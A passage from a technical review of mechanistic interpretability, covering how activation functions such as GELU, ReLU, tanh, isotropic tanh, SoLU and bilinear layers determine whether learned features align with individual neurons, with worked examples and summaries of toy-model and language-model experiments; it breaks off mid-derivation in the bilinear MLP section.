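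In a transformer, a later layer can isolate the part of the reading of b that depends on both features. The residual stream still carries b in linear form, so the later layer can subtract b/2 from the reading. In the four cases of the table, this leaves 0, 0, 0 and 0.995. The three zeros are exact at every feature strength, because the non-linear part of GELU is even and the two pre-activations are equal or opposite whenever one feature is absent. For large positive strengths, the remainder approaches half of the smaller of a and b.

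The aligned layer cannot compute this conjunction. Any linear readout of its activations has the form f(a) + g(b), even if we add a linear term from the residual stream. For any function of this form, the value with both features present plus the value with neither present equals the sum of the values with each present alone. A conjunction should return 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise, so these two sums should differ by 1. The readout must therefore be wrong by at least 0.25 in at least one of the four cases. Comparing the two layers only by how well they keep a and b apart would favor the aligned layer, even though it can't combine them.

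Computing a conjunction requires a neuron that takes both features as input. The most direct design is a neuron with activation ReLU(a + b − 1). If each feature is either 0 or 1, this activation is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. The neuron mixes two input features but matches the output feature "a and b", so whether it is aligned with a feature depends on whether we consider the input features or the output feature.

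Mixing also lets neurons multiply. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, use the approximation

GELU(x + y) − GELU(x) − GELU(y) ≈ √(2/π)·xy

to build transformer layers that multiply numbers. Their construction divides the inputs by a large constant to keep the approximation accurate, and scales the result back up afterwards. With it, they prove that a transformer can carry out a step of gradient descent on a linear regression problem given in its input. The method depends on the x² term. Because tanh has no such term, their version for tanh takes six evaluations instead of three, and ReLU, with its straight pieces, gives only a piecewise approximation.

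*Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016) gives a similar gate with four neurons, whose inputs are u + v, −u − v, u − v and −u + v. Adding the first two activations, subtracting the last two and rescaling gives approximately uv, for any smooth non-linear activation function with suitable constant terms. The rotated layer already contains two of these neurons, up to a factor of √2. With the other two added, the gate doesn't need the residual stream. For features at strength 2, the first two activations minus the last two come to 0, 0, 0 and 2.815 in the four cases.

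Hänni and colleagues asked how many neurons a layer needs to compute the AND of every pair of m features. With one neuron per pair, 100 features would take 4,950 neurons. In their design, each ReLU neuron instead reads a random subset of the features and fires if at least two of them are present. The next matrix reads off a pair by averaging over all neurons whose subsets contain both features, which dilutes the interference from other features. If the number of features present at once has a fixed limit, the number of neurons grows only as a power of log m. This result applies to features that are either present or absent, and it holds for sufficiently large m, so it doesn't give the number of neurons needed for 100 features.

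They also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already represents all these conjunctions. The readout for a pair adds the neurons where the two features' weights have the same sign and subtracts those where the signs differ. The four-neuron gate has exactly this pattern, and the random layer contains many noisy versions of it. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes another layer for the task, in which all pairs use the same densely connected neurons at once, and the weights take only two values.

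A leak between features can be harmless even when the task is to keep them apart. If b nearly always occurs with a, then b's contribution to the reading of a is usually correct. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) analyses the corresponding case in superposition, where a few underlying factors account for most of the correlation among the features. The network can then arrange the features' directions so that interference reinforces the correct values and needs no filtering.

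### Carrying unaligned features through the layer

Two neurons cannot carry rotated features without distortion, but four can. The even part of GELU cancels in a difference, which leaves

GELU(t) − GELU(−t) = t.

Suppose one neuron reads w·x and another reads −w·x, where w is any direction at the layer's input and neither neuron has a constant term. If their columns in W_out are v and −v, together they contribute exactly (w·x)v to the MLP output, as if there were no activation function. The same holds for ReLU and SiLU, whose linear parts are also half the input.

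For the rotated features, one pair of neurons has pre-activations ±(a + b)/√2 and the other has ±(a − b)/√2. Subtracting the outputs within each pair recovers (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 exactly, and W_out can rotate these back into a and b. The multiplication gate has the same four neurons but uses the sums within the pairs to approximate the product of a and b. W_out can produce both the features and their approximate product at once, in separate output directions.

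Passing each direction through in this way takes two neurons. A typical transformer MLP has four times as many neurons as x has entries, so it could pass all of x through and still have half its neurons free. Copying x is unnecessary because the residual stream already carries it past the MLP, but a pair of neurons can also move a feature from one direction of the stream to another.

Two approximate methods use one fewer neuron but are slightly inexact. Akyürek and colleagues add a large constant N to a single neuron's input, moving it to where GELU is nearly a straight line, and subtract N after the activation. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* instead shrinks the signal to a tiny range in which any smooth function with a non-zero slope is nearly straight, then scales it back up.

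A single GELU neuron flattens out on one side, but a GELU network can diverge on both sides if it contains neurons whose input weights point in opposite directions. This could explain why the network that Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) measured in *Exactness at Inference* diverges on both sides outside its training data.

Inspecting the neurons in an opposite pair one at a time can be misleading. Each neuron carries a distorted mixture of the two features, so the activation function appears to have damaged both, but the distortions cancel when W_out combines the neurons. Features that lie between neurons can therefore pass through an elementwise activation function intact, provided that the layer uses enough neurons for them and the output weights match.

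### Adding a vector before the activation

Researchers often test a direction by adding a vector along it to a representation and seeing what changes. If they add it before a GELU, the result depends on the vector's direction relative to the neuron axes.

Adding a small amount to one pre-activation changes the corresponding activation by about that amount times GELU's slope at that point. *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* gives the slope as Φ(x) + xφ(x), where φ is the standard normal density. The slope is 0.5 at zero, with a minimum of −0.129 at −√2 and a maximum of 1.129 at √2.

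In the aligned layer, adding a small amount δ along a's neuron raises the reading of a by 0.5δ if a is absent, and by 1.085δ if a is present at strength 2. Feature b neither affects the result nor changes itself. In the rotated layer, adding δ along the direction of a has these effects:

| Features present at strength 2 | Change in the reading of a | Change in the reading of b |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.50δ | 0 |
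| a alone | 1.13δ | 0 |
| b alone | 0.50δ | 0.63δ |
| both | 0.76δ | 0.26δ |

When only b is present, a small push along the direction of a raises the reading of b more than that of a. The first neuron's input is then −√2, where GELU's slope is negative, so raising the input lowers the activation, while the second neuron's activation rises steeply. Larger additions also mix the readings: adding 2 along the direction of a when only b is present moves the layer from the third row of the first table to the fourth, which raises the reading of a by 1.15 and that of b by 1.00.

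In general, adding a vector along one neuron's axis can change only that neuron's activation, by an amount that depends on that neuron's current value and not on the others'. When a vector spans several neurons, GELU usually has a different slope at each one, so the resulting change usually points in a different direction from the vector, and that direction varies from input to input. The same added vector may therefore have a clean effect in tests on one set of texts and a different effect on another.

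This also limits what an addition to the residual stream can do. If we ignore normalisation, adding v to x adds W_in v to the pre-activations. W_in usually has four times as many rows as columns, so in general no v changes only one neuron. To change a single neuron, a researcher has to change its pre-activation directly. Adding a vector after the GELU avoids the varying slopes, because any given vector added there always shifts the MLP output by the same amount.

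## Small trained networks: when features line up with neurons

A layer can represent a feature with a single neuron or with a combination of several, and which works better depends on what the next layer requires. To find out which arrangement training produces, researchers train small networks on synthetic data whose features they know exactly. Much of the current view comes from Elhage and colleagues' experiments in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

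### The same network with and without a ReLU

Each input x in these experiments is a list of numbers, and each number is one feature. A feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The network has to squeeze the list into a smaller hidden layer and then reconstruct it. The loss is the squared error, with more weight on some features than on others (their "importance"). There are two versions of the hidden layer:

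- linear: h = Wx, with output ReLU(Wᵀh + b)
- ReLU: h = ReLU(Wx), with output ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column j of W is the direction of feature j in the hidden layer. In the linear version, the output depends on W only through the product WᵀW, which stays the same when the hidden layer rotates, so two runs could reach the same solution with very different entries in W. Elhage and colleagues plotted WᵀW instead. Its diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the feature directions, and its other entries are the dot products between them. The plot shows which features the network represents and which of them overlap, but it doesn't show anything about individual hidden coordinates.

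With the ReLU, W itself became interpretable. Its entry in row i and column j is the weight from feature j to neuron i, and many neurons in the trained networks had a large weight for only one feature. The versions with and without the ReLU used the same data and loss, so the ReLU must have caused the features to align with neurons.

Suppose five neurons have to return five features exactly, even when all five are present. No pre-activation can be negative, since ReLU would replace it with zero and leave only four numbers to carry five features. So W has no negative entries. The network also uses W to read the features back out, so the columns of W must be perpendicular. Vectors without negative entries are perpendicular only if they have no non-zero coordinate in common. With five columns and five neurons, each feature therefore has its own neuron. If the network instead learned separate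 output weights, any invertible W without negative entries would work, and each neuron could mix several features.

### How often the features occur

The most detailed results come from ReLU networks with 10 features and 5 neurons, where each feature is three quarters as important as the one before it. For each feature frequency, Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 networks and showed the one with the lowest loss.

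| How often each feature is present | Neurons with a single feature | What the other neurons carry |
|---|---|---|
| about 50% or more | 5 | – |
| about 20–50% | 3 | 3 features on 2 neurons |
| 15% | 2 | 5 features on 3 neurons |
| 12% | 1 | 6 features on 4 neurons |
| 5–8% | 0 | 8 features on 5 neurons |
| 4% or less | 0 | 10 features on 5 neurons |

When features are common, the network represents only the five most important ones. As features become rarer, it represents more of them and has fewer monosemantic neurons.

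The polysemantic neurons combine features in regular patterns. In the second row of the table, the three features that share two neurons have directions close to (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). At strength 1, these features give (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) respectively after the ReLU. With a constant of −1 on the first feature's output, the output weights then return each feature correctly when it occurs alone. At 5–8%, one neuron separates important features from unimportant ones, and each feature also uses either one or three of the other four neurons, which gives eight combinations. At 4% or less, each feature uses two neurons, and five neurons form exactly ten pairs. Each of these features corresponds to a small set of neurons rather than a single one, and rotating the layer would destroy the pattern.

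Sharing becomes worthwhile when features are rare because it fails mainly when they occur together. If the features with directions (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are both present at strength 1, their pre-activations cancel and the network loses both. With each feature present with probability p, this happens with probability p², while the benefit of representing an extra feature is proportional to p. The expected loss from cancellation therefore shrinks relative to the benefit as features become rarer.

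Rarity helps only if the readout is non-linear. Shi and colleagues give the simplest case, two features stored in one dimension. As the features become rarer, the error of a ReLU readout falls towards zero relative to their variance, but every linear readout leaves at least half of that variance unexplained, however rare they are.

The table shows the best of 1,000 runs, and gradient descent may not reach such good solutions in a single attempt. Elhage and colleagues say that typical runs often ended in similar solutions, but that such small networks were hard to train.

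### A task that needs the non-linearity

Elhage and colleagues raised a serious objection to their own experiment. The network only has to copy its input, so the hidden ReLU doesn't help it and only restricts how it can encode the features. If the hidden layer has a bias term, training makes it positive, which moves the neurons into the range where ReLU is linear. Without a bias term, a network with enough features builds a substitute by averaging over many of them, since their sum is nearly constant. Training aligned features with neurons only when the network could not avoid ReLU's nonlinearity.

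In the revised task, features take values between −1 and 1, and the network has to return the absolute value of each. Two ReLU neurons can do this for one feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The input and output weights are also separate now, so sharing W can no longer cause any alignment.

With 3 features and 6 neurons, the trained network had this form, with one neuron for the positive side of each feature and one for the negative side, up to the rescaling that ReLU allows. This is because |x₁| has a crease where x₁ = 0, and only a neuron whose input depends on x₁ alone has its crease in the same place. A pair of neurons with inputs x₁ + x₂ and −(x₁ + x₂) would compute |x₁ + x₂| instead of |x₁|.

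The new task answers the objection because the network needs its ReLUs to perform it. But the task also favors alignment, since its target function treats each feature separately. In the worked example, computing "a and b" required neurons that combine both features. These results therefore support a narrower claim, that training aligns neurons with the features to which the task applies a non-linear function individually.

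With 100 features and 40 neurons, the network has room for only 20 features at two neurons each. All neurons were monosemantic when features were present at least 30% of the time. At 10%, a few were slightly polysemantic, and at 3%, a few were highly polysemantic and carried features of low importance. They were all highly polysemantic only at 0.1%. In the copying task this had already happened at 8%, so the frequency below which neurons stop being monosemantic depends on the task.

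At intermediate frequencies, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others. Anyone who looked only at the inputs that activate such a neuron most strongly would see a single feature and call the neuron monosemantic. The other features appear only at weaker activations. Elhage and colleagues note that researchers had described language-model neurons similarly.

### Asymmetric superposition

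One of these networks also contained an arrangement that is easy to follow from its weights. Suppose two features a and b share a neuron that computes ReLU(a − b) and adds its activation to both outputs. If a = 1 and b is absent, the output for a is correctly 1, but the output for b is also 1 when it should be 0. If b = −1 and a is absent, the same error appears in the output for a.

The trained network used unequal weights instead. In the example that Elhage and colleagues give, the neuron computes ReLU(2a − b/2), and its output weights are ½ for a and 2 for b. Each feature alone still produces the right value in its own output, since 2 × ½ = 1 and ½ × 2 = 1. The errors are now very different:

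- a = 1 alone gives an activation of 2, which adds 4 to the output for b.
- b = −1 alone gives an activation of ½, which adds only ¼ to the output for a.

This protects a but leaves b with a large error, which a second neuron removes. That neuron is active when a is positive and has a large negative weight to the output for b. It pushes the sum for b below zero, and the output ReLU turns this into the correct value of 0. When a and b are both present, the network may lose the value of b too, but rare features seldom occur together. The arrangement occurred twice in the network, and a few other weights remained unexplained.

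As with the opposite pairs in the worked example, studying these neurons one at a time is misleading, because the first looks like a plain detector of a.

### Why alignment can save activity

The networks so far had no penalty on their activations, so any alignment came from the task and the ReLU. Another line of work, with roots in neuroscience, starts from the fact that a neuron's firing rate can't be negative and that firing costs energy. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, proved that under certain conditions these two constraints together favor one factor per neuron. (A factor is an independent variable behind the data, much like a feature here.)

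If a layer linearly represents two independent factors, e₁ and e₂, that each vary between −1 and 1, each neuron must add a constant to keep its activation from going negative. This constant must be at least the magnitude of the neuron's lowest value. A neuron aligned with one factor needs a constant of 1. A neuron that reads (e₁ + e₂)/√2 needs √2, because both factors can be −1 at once. The squared constants of the two neurons add up to 2 in the aligned layer and 4 in a layer rotated by 45 degrees. If the factors are uniformly distributed, their variance adds 2/3 in either case, so the total mean squared activity is 2.67 when aligned and 4.67 when rotated.

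The first theorem generalizes this calculation. It assumes that the factors are independent, with mean zero and the same variance and symmetric range, and that the activations are a linear function of the factors, are never negative, and have a fixed total variance. Under these assumptions, each neuron encodes at most one factor in every layer that minimizes mean squared activity. A second theorem extends the result to layers that receive perpendicular mixtures of the factors and must allow a linear readout to reproduce them, with the overall size of the readout weights fixed.

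The published version of the second theorem left out the assumption that the activations are linear in the factors, and a later correction gives a counterexample. The counterexample uses the opposite pairs from the worked example, here with ReLU. Let u and v be the two factors rotated by 45 degrees, and let four neurons compute ReLU(u), ReLU(−u), ReLU(v) and ReLU(−v). No constants are needed, and the squared activations in each pair add up to u² or v². The mean squared activity is 2/3, half that of the best linear layer with as many neurons and the same size of readout weights, yet every neuron mixes both factors.

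A rotation does not change u² + v², so opposite pairs aligned with the factors also have a squared-activity penalty of exactly 2/3. When such pairs are available, the penalty does not favor the neuron axes over any others.

A penalty on the plain sum of activations does depend on the direction. The sum for the same four neurons is |u| + |v|. When a factor of strength s occurs alone, the penalty is s if the pairs are aligned and 1.41s if they are rotated. If both factors are always present and uniform between −1 and 1, the average penalty is 1 when aligned and 0.94 when rotated, so it is slightly lower with mixing. It is lower with alignment as long as each factor is present less than about 88% of the time. This fits two findings that might otherwise seem to conflict. Whittington and colleagues, whose factors were always present, report that sparsity constraints did not separate them. Elhage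 and colleagues used sparse features and found that a penalty on the sum of activations easily removed superposition from their toy networks, but raised the loss.

Whittington and colleagues support their claim about non-linear layers with experiments. They trained networks on mixtures of six independent factors. Networks with one linear hidden layer gave each factor its own neurons only if training combined non-negativity with penalties on both activations and weights. Without a penalty on weights, a network can shrink its activations and enlarge the next layer's weights to compensate. In ReLU networks with five hidden layers, every layer separated the factors when the inputs were the mixtures themselves, but only the later layers did when the inputs were the cubes of the mixtures.

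Independence is a stronger condition than necessary. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) found the exact condition for linear autoencoders, which are networks that reconstruct their own input. Consider a neuron that adds two uncorrelated variables, each between −1 and 1. If both are sometimes at −1 together, the neuron needs a constant of 2 to keep its activity from going negative. The square of that constant is 4, while two separate neurons would need constants of 1 each, whose squares total 2. But if the sum never falls below −1.2, the mixed neuron needs a constant of only 1.2, whose square is 1.44, less than the total for separate neurons. The condition therefore depends on whether the variables' extreme values occur together, as well as on the correlations between the variables.

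In one dataset, Dorrell and colleagues turned an aligned optimum into a mixed one by removing a single data point. A ReLU network showed the same tendency when it had to report which region of an image contained a lit pixel and where in that region the pixel was. Its hidden neurons separated the two variables when the variables were independent. The neurons mixed them when the researchers removed combinations of extreme values from the data, but not when they removed combinations along the diagonal. Without the penalties and non-negativity, the neurons did not separate even independent variables.

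According to *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026), non-negativity and energy cost break rotational symmetry in the brain. The paper adds that biological neurons differ in their individual constraints, which also breaks the permutation symmetry that an MLP keeps.

The theory fits language models only loosely. GELU activations can be slightly negative, and a gated neuron can take large values of either sign. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, is common in machine learning, but penalties on activations are less common. Dorrell and colleagues also assume more neurons than variables, which rules out superposition.

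### Later networks that compute with shared neurons

The absolute-value networks handled more features than they could have with separate neurons for each, which researchers call computation in superposition. Later work has corrected and extended this result. In 2025, Braun and colleagues presented a network that appeared to compute the ReLU of 100 sparse features with 50 neurons. It did better than a network that computes 50 of them perfectly and ignores the rest.

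Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. The features entered along random directions that were only nearly perpendicular, so the residual connection added a little of each feature to the outputs for the others. The neurons lowered the loss by correcting this interference. When Bhagat and colleagues removed the interference, the advantage disappeared. When they continued training a network without the interference it had originally been trained with, its loss immediately returned to that of the 50-feature solution.

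*Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* reports that neurons do share features when the loss uses a higher power of the error. The network is the one mentioned earlier, with 100 rare features, 50 neurons and no residual connection. When trained on squared errors, it learned half the features perfectly and ignored the rest. With the fourth power, it learned all 100 about equally well, and the other exponents tested, from 2.5 to 8, had the same effect. These higher exponents penalize large errors so heavily that ignoring 50 features is no longer a good way to reduce the loss.

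In the shared solution, each feature drives five to seven neurons with weights of about 0.34 and has slightly negative weights to all others. Each neuron is driven by 10 to 12 features. The set of neurons a feature drives identifies that feature. In the paper's experiment, moving the activations produced by one feature onto the neurons of another always made the second feature the network's largest output. Training led to the same solution when features entered along random directions of a larger space.

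Both versions were trained on equally sparse data, so sparsity alone does not determine whether neurons share features. This seems to conflict with the results from the 2022 networks, which shared neurons under a squared error. A likely reason is that those networks had a ReLU at the output, which removes negative leaks, while the output here is linear.

Sharing does not require a shortage of neurons either. *Compressed Computation* trained networks on the pairwise AND task from the worked example, usually with three of 100 features present at a time. Even with 4,950 neurons, enough for one per pair, every neuron took input from all 100 features, with typical weights of 0.1 for about three quarters of them and −0.25 for the rest, and contributed to every output. The readout for a pair follows the same sign pattern as in the random layer described earlier. The paper's explanation is that this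 lets each output average over more neurons, which reduces the noise from unrelated features. With ten or more features present at a time, training tended to find poorer solutions.

The neuron basis can be the right one for analyzing a network even when every neuron is polysemantic. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, fully explained several small networks, trained on Boolean functions, by sorting their weights and biases by sign. In these networks, each feature is encoded across several neurons, and different features share neurons. The method depends on the neuron axes because a rotation would scramble the signs.

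### From toy networks to language models

These experiments show that an elementwise activation function can lead training to align features with neurons, but that the same kind of network can also end up with every neuron polysemantic. To predict which will happen in a language model, we would need to know how often its features occur and how much each matters to the loss. Elhage and colleagues list estimating both as an open problem. The later experiments show that we would also need to know the form of the loss and the kind of computation.

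The toy data also assume part of what researchers would like to test, because each feature is already a separate number in the input. Elhage and colleagues describe this input as the activations of an imagined larger network whose neurons match its features perfectly. Experiments on this data therefore cannot show whether text has a fixed list of such features.

The networks above use ReLU, while many language models use GELU or SiLU. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research repeated some of the 2022 experiments with a linear hidden layer and several activation functions at the output. He found that the conditions under which features shared dimensions changed considerably with the activation function, so the percentages in the table may not carry over to GELU.

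Some observations of larger networks agree with the toy results. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, polysemantic neurons become more common in later layers, where we would expect features to be more specific and therefore rarer. Elhage and colleagues also found that neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are extremely polysemantic, and suggest that this layer distinguishes between rare meanings of the same word. Both explanations rest on guesses about how rare the features are. Features that don't line up with single neurons also make neurons polysemantic, even without superposition, so counting polysemantic neurons cannot establish superposition.

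## Changing the activation function and observing the representation

In the small networks above, adding a ReLU to the hidden layer aligned many features with neurons. If the activation function determines which axes features align with, a function built around other axes should align features with those axes instead, and a function with no preferred axes should remove the alignment. Experiments have tested both predictions, though only in small networks. Other researchers have changed the activation function of language models to make the models easier to interpret.

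### Moving the axes

To test the first prediction, we need to measure whether representations cluster around given directions. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) provides such a measure and compares it to a spotlight that turns in a dusty room and lights up more dust when it points at the corners.

1. Take two of the directions that the activation function singles out. Together they span a plane.
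2. Point a unit vector along one of them and turn it through a full circle in that plane.
3. At each angle, count the share of representations that point within a fixed angle of the turning vector. In the main results this angle is 26 degrees (a cosine of at least 0.9).
4. Repeat this for every pair of directions, and plot the share against the angle.

When the axes are perpendicular, representations that cluster around them produce a peak every 90 degrees. If the representations cluster midway between the axes, which Bird calls anti-alignment, the peaks fall halfway between these angles.

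To move the axes, Bird wrote tanh in terms of a set of perpendicular unit vectors b₁, …, bₙ:

σ(z) = Σᵢ tanh(bᵢ·z) bᵢ.

This is ordinary tanh if the bᵢ are the standard axes, and if they are rotated, tanh acts on the coordinates along the new directions. Bird also built versions with other numbers of evenly spread directions, adjusted so that the function still equals tanh along each direction.

The networks were autoencoders for small images, either MNIST's handwritten digits or CIFAR's colour photographs. In the smaller networks, no activation function came before the measured layer, so the limits on tanh's output could not directly shape that layer's vectors. In a digit network with 24 neurons and rotated axes, the share was very low before training, but after training it rose and fell in step with the rotated axes. In a similar network with 10 neurons, Bird repeated the measurement with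 the standard axes and with random directions, and neither gave a comparable signal.

For perpendicular axes, we could have predicted this from the behaviour of ordinary tanh networks. Let O be the matrix whose columns are the new axes, so that σ(z) = O tanh(Oᵀz). Merging Oᵀ into the weights before the function and O into the weights after it gives an ordinary tanh network. Training preserves this equivalence because Bird drew the initial weights from a normal distribution that is the same in every direction, and used gradient descent with momentum, where rotating the weights rotates every later step. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* explains that the common optimiser Adam lacks this property because it scales the step for each coordinate separately. So if tanh networks align with the standard axes, these networks must align with the columns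 of O just as often. The experiment is still a useful check that nothing else in the set-up favours the standard axes.

The versions with other numbers of directions are more informative, because no rotation turns them into ordinary tanh networks. With n + 1 directions in n dimensions, representations clustered away from the directions in the small networks and around them in the larger networks. With 4n directions, some networks showed alignment and others anti-alignment. The directions built into the function therefore influenced where representations clustered, but did not determine whether the clusters formed on those directions or between them. Bird suggests that anti-alignment may offer room for more clusters. Ten perpendicular axes provide 20 positions along an axis, counting both signs, but 1,024 positions midway between all ten. Clusters in the midway positions interfere with each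 other more.

The representations of a whole dataset can also cluster without features lying along axes. In some planes of the 24-neuron network, the spotlight contained about 90% of the test images at its peak. A cone this narrow would contain about one in two billion if the representations pointed in random directions. But a direction shared by nearly all the images cannot distinguish one digit from another.

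Bird also compared activations across image classes. One axis in a larger CIFAR network had strongly negative values for ships and aeroplanes and positive values for frogs, horses and deer, which might reflect how much sky or water a picture contains. Several other axes responded in almost the same way. Bird picked these examples by hand and calls the interpretation subjective. Some other axes showed no such differences between classes.

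### Removing the axes

*Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, a follow-up by the same author, compares ordinary tanh with the isotropic tanh described earlier, which changes a vector's length but not its direction. The two functions give the same output for vectors that lie along an axis, but ordinary tanh can change the direction of other vectors. For example, it maps (3, 1) to (0.995, 0.762), which increases the angle to the first axis from 18 to 37 degrees. Isotropic tanh maps (3, 1) to (0.945, 0.315), which keeps the angle at 18 degrees.

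The networks were again autoencoders, with every component except the activation function chosen to treat all directions alike. A classifier would have worked less well because its output has one coordinate per class, which also singles out axes. To inspect a trained network, the paper takes the representations close to the plane through two axes and plots their positions in that plane. The representations tended to form narrow clusters arranged symmetrically about the axes with ordinary tanh, but tended to remain spread out continuously with isotropic tanh. The paper reports the same pattern for functions based on leaky ReLU. In preliminary results, stronger clustering was associated with higher reconstruction error.

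However, the isotropic function changes more than the symmetry. Ordinary tanh applies a separate non-linear function to each of n coordinates, while isotropic tanh multiplies the whole vector by a single number. The output of one isotropic layer and the weights around it therefore has the form

m(x) = c + s(x)(Mx + d),

where s(x) is a single number that depends on the length of the pre-activation vector. No layer of this kind, however wide, can compute the absolute values of two features at once, which was the task that aligned neurons with features in the small ReLU networks. The continuous representations might therefore come partly from the weaker non-linearity and not only from the missing axes. The same caution applies to the reconstruction error, because even a linear autoencoder reconstructs small images fairly well. A task that needs more non-linearity could favour ordinary tanh.

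*Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* trains isotropic classifiers with two or three hidden layers. One set of networks, with two hidden layers of 100 units, learned to sort Caltech256 photographs into 256 categories. Rotating the units into the one-to-one arrangement described earlier changed the outputs by less than 0.001%, which is consistent with rounding error. After the rotation, and without retraining, removing the 25 least influential units from a layer changed the outputs by about 1% or less, and removing half the layer's units changed them by about 4%.

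In another experiment, networks trained on digits, pictures of clothing and the letters A to J together reached test accuracies of about 94%, 85% and 87% respectively. Networks that added and removed units during training did about as well as networks of fixed width. These results don't show how much accuracy networks lose by using an isotropic function instead of ReLU or GELU. The paper tests whether its method for changing a network's width works, and uses isotropic tanh as a placeholder that may not be the best choice. It also notes that isotropic networks, unlike elementwise ones, have no general proof that they can approximate any function.

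The paper uses these networks to argue that neurons are an artefact of how people design activation functions. A designer could move an elementwise function's permutation symmetry to rotated axes by replacing each permutation matrix P with RPRᵀ, where R is a rotation. The columns of R would then act as the neurons. The paper traces the habit of applying a function to one coordinate at a time back to McCulloch and Pitts, who modelled individual nerve cells as logical units in 1943.

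The networks with rotated axes suggest that neurons are still informative once the designer has chosen an activation function. These networks' representations clustered around an arbitrary set of directions simply because the activation function used those directions.

### Making the axes stronger

Researchers at Anthropic tried the opposite approach in language models. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced GELU with a function meant to push features onto single neurons:

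SoLU(z) = z ⊙ softmax(z).

The softmax turns z into positive numbers that add up to 1, with entry i proportional to exp(zᵢ), so large coordinates suppress small ones. For example, SoLU maps (4, 0, 0, 0) to (3.79, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Both inputs have length 4, but SoLU keeps 95% of the length of the first, which lies along an axis, and only 25% of the length of the second. GELU keeps almost 100% of the first and 98% of the second. A feature spread over many neurons therefore loses far more strength in a SoLU layer than in a GELU layer.

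On its own, SoLU made a model perform like an ordinary one 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and rescales the result to a standard size, directly after the SoLU. With this change, models ranging from one layer to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models within 5% of their size. SoLU is not an elementwise activation function, because its softmax combines all the coordinates. But the LayerNorm cancels the softmax's denominator, so SoLU followed by LayerNorm computes the same result as the elementwise function z·exp(z) followed by LayerNorm.

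To test whether the neurons had become easier to interpret, some of the researchers rated 660 of them without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, they spent one or two minutes reading about 20 text snippets that activated it strongly. They marked it as interpretable if a single rule could explain at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer models, the share was 42% with SoLU and 33% without it. Only 60 neurons were rated per model, so this gap is about five neurons, or one standard error, and could easily be due to chance.

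SoLU also accounted for only part of the improvement. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU came out about halfway between the other two. The raters' standards differed too, with one counting about 20% of the ordinary neurons as interpretable and the others about 40%.

The gains did make some neurons easier to study. For example, Elhage and colleagues found a neuron that was active on numbers only when the numbers were counts of people, and three others that responded to the word "die", one in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans. Before SoLU, they had made almost no progress in understanding neurons in early layers.

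### Features hidden by the extra LayerNorm

The LayerNorm that restored performance can also undo SoLU's effect on features spread over many neurons. SoLU shrinks such a feature, but when no strong feature is present, the LayerNorm can scale it back up. The next matrix then receives the feature at a useful strength, even though it barely shows in the pre-LayerNorm activations that the raters examined. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the models carried two kinds of features, some on single neurons and others spread over many neurons with small activations.

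They looked for signs of this in a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this interpretation. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. The comparison was informal, covered one neuron and was not blinded, but the result fits the finding that SoLU alone hurt performance. If the models rely on features spread over several neurons, suppressing those features should raise the loss, and restoring their scale should lower it again.

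In a note added later, the researchers wrote that they had become more pessimistic about the rating method. Strong activations show only whether a neuron has one meaning when highly active, so a polysemantic neuron with one dominant feature, like some in the toy networks, would pass the test. SoLU makes this problem worse because it increases the difference between strong and weak activations. The increase from 35% to 60% is therefore evidence that more neurons have a recognisable main feature, but not that they represent only that feature.

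SoLU strengthens the neuron basis to make it readable, whereas isotropic functions remove it to keep it from shaping what the network learns. Both changes could mislead anyone who inspects the model. Elhage and colleagues warn that readable neurons could make people wrongly believe they understand all of a layer's features. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* notes that many interpretability tools rely on separate clusters, so removing the axes could make a network harder to audit, and a developer could do this deliberately.

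The experiments also give weak evidence that pulling representations towards the axes can hurt performance. SoLU without LayerNorm did worse than GELU, and the autoencoders with stronger clustering tended to reconstruct images less accurately. But the comparisons involve very different tasks and network sizes, and each changes more than the pull towards the axes.

### Bilinear MLPs: exact units that are not neurons

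Instead of making the neurons more readable, one can choose a layer whose computation splits exactly into other units. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, removed the activation function from a gated MLP, which leaves

h = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx), m = W_out h.

The layer is still non-linear, because it multiplies two functions of x. Doubling x makes m four times as large.

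The product still acts on each coordinate separately. By the same argument as for gated units, the only matrices that can pass through it are those that reorder or rescale the neurons, so the axes of h are as special as before. But both factors are linear functions of the same x, so the output can also be written another way.

Choose a direction u in the output, and let c_a be the weight with which neuron a contributes to it. Let w_a and v_a be the rows of W and V for that neuron. Then

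u·m = Σ_a c_a (w_a·x)(v_a·x) = xᵀQx,

where Q is a symmetric matrix that depends only on the weights and u. Every symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors eᵢ with real eigenvalues λᵢ, so

u·m = Σᵢ λᵢ (eᵢ·x)².

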